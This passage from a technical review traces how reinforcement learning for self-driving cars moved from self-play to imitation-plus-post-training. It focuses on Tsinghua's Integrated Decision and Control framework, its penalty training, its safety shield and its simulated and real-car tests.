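The first term is the loss of PPO, a widely used actor-critic method. In the second, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's action probabilities $\pi_\theta$ are from the anchor's probabilities $\tau$ in the same situation $o$, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The rest of the reward was 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road.

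They tested the policies on 10,000 recorded scenes in which the other road users repeated their recorded movements. These are the shares of scenes with a collision that was the policy's fault:

| Human driving used | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.1% |
| 10 minutes | 25.0% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 12.5% | 0.7% |
| 3 hours | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| 30 hours | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| 52 days | 1.6% | – |

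Self-play without demonstrations did better than imitation of 30 hours of driving, which supports the 2020 paper's criticism that imitation needs a lot of data. But adding 30 minutes of human driving cut the rate by two-thirds, and more data made little difference. These results support the abstract's claim to avoid a "large amount" of labelled data better than the title's broader claim to do without it.

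With the 30-minute anchor, the policy left the road in 1.4% of scenes instead of 0.6%. This offset the gain, so the share of trips it completed without any failure stayed at about 97%. But its collisions were much less severe. Only 2% of them involved a change in speed of more than 15 mph, compared with 23% without an anchor. The other cars replayed recordings and couldn't react to the policy, and Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how well the results would carry over to real roads. Even the self-play without demonstrations took its maps, starting positions and goals from recorded traffic.

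### Imitation first, trial and error second

Systems that drive from camera images have mostly kept imitation as the first stage. In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to imitate 2,000 hours of human driving, then rebuilt 4,305 risky moments from the recordings as photorealistic 3D scenes. They trained the policy further by trial and error in 3,968 of these scenes and kept the other 337 for testing.

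During this second stage, they varied the mix of reinforcement learning and further imitation. With imitation alone, the collision ratio was 0.229, or about 77 of the 337 test scenes. With reinforcement learning alone, it was 0.143, or 48 scenes. With four steps of reinforcement learning for each step of imitation, it fell to 0.089, or 30 scenes. The four-to-one mix also stayed closer to the human path than reinforcement learning alone did. An eight-to-one mix had a collision ratio of 0.125, so the evidence that mixing helps seems stronger than the evidence that four to one is the best ratio.

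All of these policies learned from human driving. Even the "reinforcement learning alone" version began with imitation, and its reward penalised it for straying too far from the human driver's path. The experiment therefore shows that trial and error improves a policy that began with imitation, but it doesn't show how well a policy would drive without labelled data. Gao and colleagues do share one part of the 2020 design, as they also separate steering from speed, with different rewards for each.

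*World Engine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the same order of training on a much larger scale. For its test on a production system from Huawei, the team first trained a policy on more than 80,000 hours of driving logs. Shengbo Eben Li, the corresponding author of the 2020 paper, is one of *World Engine*'s 20 authors. The method differs greatly from that of the 2020 paper, but co-authorship does not establish that he changed his position on human labels.

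The argument for the second stage is close to the one from 2020, that dangerous situations are too rare in recordings. When the team increased the number of training scenes in a public dataset from about 12,000 to 103,000, performance kept improving in ordinary situations but levelled off in rare ones. *World Engine* therefore finds recorded scenes in which the trained policy fails, rebuilds them in 3D and generates variations, such as a car that cuts in more sharply. It then trains the policy on these, with a penalty for moving too far from the imitation-trained version. The team estimates that the same improvement on the rare scenes would have required 14 times more recorded data.

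Reinforcement learning reduced the Huawei system's collisions by up to 45.5% in a simulator with more than 10,000 scenarios. The team then tested the system on about 200 km of driving in and around Shanghai, and no human had to take over. This road test goes beyond the other studies' simulations, but it was short. Zero takeovers in 200 km is still consistent with a true rate of one every 67 km, and about 65 km of the distance was a second run over the same route.

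*World Engine* calls the second stage **post-training**, a term borrowed from language models. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines it as a stage that follows an initial policy and is meant to improve how the car behaves when its actions affect what happens next. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) also reports fewer collisions after reinforcement learning in a simulator built from recorded scenes.

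Researchers are still working on training without demonstrations. *SHRED* (2026) trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together by self-play from computer-generated starting positions, with different rewards for each group. It also describes TerraTransfer, a system that connects a self-play policy to a pretrained vision network so the policy can drive from images without expert demonstrations. The main obstacle on real roads is dealing with other people, and *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play policies can behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with human drivers.

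PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, says it combines self-play with real driving data. Its learned planner proposes several paths, and a separate safety layer checks them for collisions before the truck follows one.

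## How did the lab move from this design to integrated decision and control?

In March 2021, ten months after the final version of the hierarchical paper came out, its five authors and three colleagues released a quite different design. *Integrated Decision and Control* (Guan, Ren and colleagues, 2021) proposed a framework (IDC) that generates several possible paths from the road layout and uses trained networks to select one and follow it. Yang Guan, the first author, was the third author of the 2020 paper.

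In their review of earlier work, Guan and colleagues write that the two-lane highway system "designs complicated reward functions" for the master policy and the three maneuvers. Duan, Li and colleagues had written in 2020 that the master policy's reward could be "very simple". Both descriptions are defensible, since each of the seven rewards is short, but someone had to devise them all and an intersection would need new ones.

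The link between the 2020 design and IDC is an inference from the shared authors, the citation and the methods. Guan and colleagues don't present IDC as the successor to that design.

### Older doubts about safety

The 2021 paper lists three further problems with reinforcement learning for driving: a policy's actions are hard to interpret, training is slow, and there is no explicit way to impose a safety limit. In the 2020 system, for instance, a crash only ended the trip with a reward of 0.

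Duan and Li had these doubts before the 2020 paper appeared in its journal. In March 2020, Wen, Duan, Li and colleagues wrote in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization* that unexplainable behaviour and the lack of safety guarantees were the two main reasons reinforcement learning was rarely used in real vehicles. Their method adds a network that estimates risk to the actor and critic, and limits how far the policy can change in one update. They tested it on two simulated driving tasks. The method treats safety as a constraint instead of another term in the reward, and IDC does the same.

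### Paths first, traffic second

When a car is about to turn left at an intersection onto a road with three lanes, IDC's upper layer draws three paths, one into each lane. Each is a cubic Bézier curve, a smooth curve defined by four points. The paths don't account for other vehicles or include timing, so engineers can compute them in advance and store them in the map. Each path also has an expected speed, which engineers can set from speed limits, signs and traffic lights, though it was fixed in the simulations.

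The lower layer deals with the traffic. For each path, it poses a constrained optimal control problem: find the steering and acceleration over the next 2.5 seconds, in 25 steps, that minimise the cost

$$J = \sum_{i=0}^{24} \left[ (x_i^{\text{ref}} - x_i)^\top Q\, (x_i^{\text{ref}} - x_i) + u_i^\top R\, u_i \right]$$

while at every step

$$\begin{aligned} \text{distance to each other vehicle} &\ge D_{\text{veh}} \\ \text{distance to the road edge} &\ge D_{\text{road}} \\ \text{position} &\le \text{stop line, if the light is red} \end{aligned}$$

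Here $x_i$ is the car's state, including its position, speed and heading, and $x_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the desired state at the nearest point on the path. The controls $u_i$ are the front wheel angle and the acceleration. The matrices $Q$ and $R$ contain the weights, which are 0.04 for the squared distance from the path in metres and 0.01 for the squared speed error in metres per second.

Suppose an oncoming car would force the turning car to drive 4 m/s below its expected speed on the middle path. Ignoring the other terms, the cost of that path is $25 \times 0.01 \times 4^2 = 4$. On the outer path, the turning car could pass behind the oncoming car and lose only 1 m/s, but it would average 1 metre off the path while moving across. The cost would then be $25 \times (0.04 + 0.01) = 1.25$, so the car takes the outer path.

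The lower layer predicts whether a path is clear by assuming that every other vehicle keeps its current speed and either goes straight or turns along a fixed arc, so the car plans as if other vehicles will not brake for it.

Each of these problems can have hundreds of variables and thousands of constraints, and the car would have to solve one per path ten times a second. Guan and colleagues considered this too much for an on-board computer, so they trained two networks in advance to approximate the solutions. The critic estimates the cost of following a path, and the actor outputs the wheel angle and acceleration. On the road, the software runs the critic once for each path, picks the path with the lowest estimated cost, and runs the actor on it. IDC therefore uses its critic to choose paths while driving, whereas the 2020 system needed its critics only during training.

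This is also what Guan and colleagues mean by calling IDC interpretable. Engineers can check the critic's output because it approximates a cost they can calculate by other means. But the critic learns to predict only the tracking cost, not the penalty for getting too close to other cars, so its estimate for a path won't reflect whether the actor follows that path unsafely.

### A penalty that grows

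IDC relies less on trial and error than the 2020 system did. The earlier system tried a steering change and compared the result with the critic's estimate. IDC's training program contains the car's equations of motion, so it can calculate directly how a slightly larger wheel angle would change the cost over the next 25 steps. The program stores situations that simulated cars encounter and reuses them as starting points for these calculations.

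The remaining difficulty is the constraints. Guan and colleagues handle them with the **generalized exterior point method** (GEP), which turns each violation into an extra cost:

$$J_p = J_{\text{actor}} + \rho\, J_{\text{penalty}}, \qquad J_{\text{penalty}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i \sum_e \max\{0, -g_e(s_i)\}^2\right]$$

The first term is the average tracking cost. The margin $g_e$ is positive when the car satisfies constraint $e$ and negative when it doesn't, so the penalty is zero when the car satisfies every constraint. Training alternates between adjusting the actor by gradient descent for a set number of iterations and increasing the penalty factor $\rho$.

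A simple case shows why $\rho$ has to grow. Suppose the car lowers its tracking cost by 1 for every metre closer it passes to another vehicle. If it intrudes $g$ metres into the safety distance at one step, the total cost changes by $-g + \rho g^2$, which is lowest at $g = 1/(2\rho)$. The best policy therefore intrudes by 50 cm when $\rho = 1$ and by 5 cm when $\rho = 10$. The intrusion never reaches zero at any finite $\rho$.

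Guan and colleagues prove that GEP converges to the best policy that satisfies the constraints. The proof requires $\rho$ to grow without limit and each round of gradient descent to end close enough to that round's optimum. In their experiments, $\rho$ started at 1 and rose by 10% every 10,000 iterations, reaching only about 6.7 after 200,000. The second condition is also hard to verify for a neural network. The proof therefore supports the general approach but doesn't establish that the trained policy keeps the required distance.

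### Half a second of protection

Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the policy has "no strict safety guarantee", because training checks the constraints in only a finite sample of the infinitely many possible traffic situations, and because a real network can't represent the ideal policy exactly.

They therefore add a **safety shield** between the actor and the car. It predicts the next five steps, or half a second, and checks for collisions with other vehicles and the road edge. If the actor's choice would break a constraint, the shield substitutes the nearest action that wouldn't:

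$$u^{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{u \in \mathcal{U}_{\text{safe}}} \lVert u - u^* \rVert^2$$

Here $u^*$ is the actor's choice and $\mathcal{U}_{\text{safe}}$ is the set of actions that the shield predicts to be safe. The shield predicts only half a second ahead, but a car at 36 km/h that brakes at 6 m/s² takes 1.7 seconds to stop, so by the time the shield predicts a collision, no action may be able to prevent it. Guan and colleagues don't specify what the car does in that case. The shield also relies on the assumption that other vehicles hold their speed.

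### Two kinds of hierarchy

Both designs have two levels, but they divide the work differently.

| | 2020 hierarchy | IDC |
|---|---|---|
| Upper level | A trained network chooses a maneuver | Geometry provides candidate paths, and the critic in the lower level chooses one |
| Safety | Low or negative rewards for crashes | Explicit limits, with a growing penalty in training and a shield on the road |
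| Vehicle model | Simulates the result of each action | Also supplies the gradients for training |
| Human input | Three maneuvers, seven rewards, and the inputs for each network | Path shapes, expected speeds, cost weights, safe distances, and a model of how other cars move |

In IDC, a lane change no longer needs its own policy or a definition of when it ends, because it is just a switch to a different path. The car can also switch back if the traffic changes. However, it can choose only among paths that someone has drawn, although the actor may deviate from them to avoid a collision.

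IDC doesn't use recordings of human driving either, but it requires at least as much engineering knowledge as the 2020 design. Much of that knowledge is easier to specify, such as the shape of a road or the minimum distance between two cars. The cost weights are harder to specify because they determine how much delay is worth a metre's detour, and designing a reward requires the same sort of judgement.

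### A hundred trips through an intersection

Guan and colleagues tested IDC at a simulated intersection with traffic lights and three lanes in each direction. SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, sent 800 vehicles an hour down each lane. They compared IDC with a rule-based planner, which searched for a clear trajectory and tracked it, and with a model-free reinforcement-learning policy, meaning one that learned from rewards without using the vehicle's equations. These are the results of 100 simulations:

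| | IDC | Rule-based | Model-free RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| Red-light violations | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Decisions that took over 1 second | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Average time to pass | 7.9 s | 24.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Computing time, upper quantile | 5.8 ms | 74.0 ms | 4.9 ms |
| Discomfort from acceleration | 1.84 | 1.41 | 3.21 |

IDC's advantage over the rule-based planner is speed. It got through the intersection in a third of the time and never delayed a decision, but its ride was less smooth. Neither had a collision or ran a red light, though with no collisions in 100 trips, the true collision rate could still be as high as 3%.

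The model-free policy did badly partly because of its reward, which Guan and colleagues describe as 100 for passing safely and −100 for a collision. This reward has no direct penalty for running a red light, while IDC had the stop line as a constraint. IDC also had the shield, and the experiment doesn't separate the shield's effect from the effect of training. Guan and colleagues also didn't run the 2020 hierarchy at the intersection or compare training speeds, so their complaints about complicated rewards and slow learning weren't directly tested.

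In another experiment, they solved the same control problems during the drive with **model predictive control** (MPC), which recomputes the best controls at every step. MPC and the trained networks chose the same path and similar steering and acceleration. The networks took less than 10 milliseconds per decision, while MPC took about 1,000, ten times the interval between decisions. The size of this gap depends on the solver, and they used a general-purpose one called Ipopt. Li of Tsinghua University later co-wrote *Fast Online Computation of MPC-Based Integrated Decision Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), so the lab was still working on solving the problem during the drive.

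### A real car in simulated traffic

Guan and colleagues also put the networks in a Changan CS55, an ordinary production car, and drove it through a real intersection. For legal reasons, the other vehicles and the traffic lights existed only in the SUMO simulator. The car sent its position to the simulator, which returned data on the surrounding traffic, and the networks used this to steer and accelerate the car.

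The team made nine runs, three each for turning left, going straight and turning right, and continued each one until the car had passed without a collision or traffic violation. In one left turn, a fast car approached from the opposite direction, and the test car slowed and switched to a path that passed behind it. When a slower car followed, the test car accelerated, moved over two paths and went first. Every decision took less than 15 milliseconds.

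In a separate test, a person interfered with the steering twice during a left turn, first by turning the wheel too far left and later by straightening it. The system corrected the car's course each time and completed the turn. The team also added random errors to the readings. Driving barely changed when the typical error in another car's position was up to 15 cm, but larger errors made the steering less steady.

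The 2020 paper had no comparable runs. These runs show that the networks can control a real car. They don't test whether the car can detect other road users, since it received their exact positions, or how it would cope with people who react to it, since a program drove the other cars.

### Pedestrians, and a problem of order

*Integrated Decision and Control* dealt only with cars. Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2021) added cyclists and pedestrians in *Self-learned Intelligence for Integrated Decision and Control of Automated Vehicles*. Adding them exposed a weakness in the networks' input format. A standard network has a fixed number of inputs in a fixed order, so engineers might assign the first few to the nearest pedestrian and the next few to the second nearest. When the second pedestrian becomes the nearest, the two pedestrians' data swap positions, and the car may steer or brake abruptly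 although almost nothing has changed on the road.

Ren and colleagues trained another network to encode each road user as a list of 155 numbers, and then added the lists together. The sum doesn't depend on the order of the road users, and its length is the same however many there are. In 100 simulations, this version of IDC had one collision, compared with eight for IDC with fixed inputs and two for a rule-based driver. The improvement over fixed inputs is unlikely to be chance, but one collision compared with two is no evidence that IDC was safer than the rule-based driver. IDC was much faster, though, taking 24 seconds per trip compared with the rule-based driver's 66.

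With eight collisions, the original design fell short of its earlier perfect score once the traffic included pedestrians, though Ren and colleagues don't mention using a safety shield. They also changed the cost weights, raising the one for distance from the path from 0.04 to 0.8. Guan and colleagues had criticised rewards for needing this kind of adjustment from one task to the next.

### From distance limits to feasible states

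The lab continued to use hierarchies and rewards after IDC. Tsinghua University lists Li as a co-author of *Safe-State Enhancement Method for Autonomous Driving via Direct Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2023), which adds safety to a hierarchical design. Duan, Guan and Li returned to multi-lane roads in *Encoding Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Autonomous Driving in Multi-Lane Scenarios* (2024).

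Another line of work concerns a gap in IDC's idea of safety. A car can satisfy every distance limit now and still be unable to avoid breaking one later. If the car doing 90 km/h behind a truck doing 70 brakes at 4 m/s², the gap shrinks by about 3.9 metres before their speeds match. The car can still avoid a collision if the gap is 11 metres when it starts braking, but not if the gap is 3 metres, even though it hasn't touched anything yet.

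*Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes this distinction explicit. Its **feasibility function** is zero or negative in states from which the policy can keep satisfying the constraints, and positive in all others. The states where it is zero or negative form the policy's feasible region, and the method seeks a policy with the largest possible region. A driver who brakes late has a smaller feasible region than one who brakes early. For IDC, such a function would address the problem of a shield that checks only half a second ahead.

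*Feasible Policy Iteration With Guaranteed Safe Exploration* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) aims to keep the policy safe during training as well, while it is still trying out actions. This matters most for a car that learns on the road, since crashes in a simulator do no harm. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) considers the case in which the model of the system is uncertain.

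### Ninety-nine bends

In a more recent test on a real road, in October 2025, a driverless race car from the university completed a 10-kilometre mountain course with 99 sharp bends in wet, foggy conditions. It finished in 16 minutes and 10 seconds, an average of 37 km/h. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua sets world record at AI racing championship*, the car used reinforcement learning and predictive control, and Li was one of three faculty members who guided the student team.

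The race was a harder test of vehicle control than the nine runs in 2021, and the car had to work out its own position where satellite signals were unreliable. The race did not test driving among other road users, and the university doesn't name IDC as the method. In simulation, the team had first tried planning and control algorithms developed for city roads, but these failed on the mountain. The students then added the angle, gradient and friction of every bend to their models, which brought the car to within 20 cm of its planned path.
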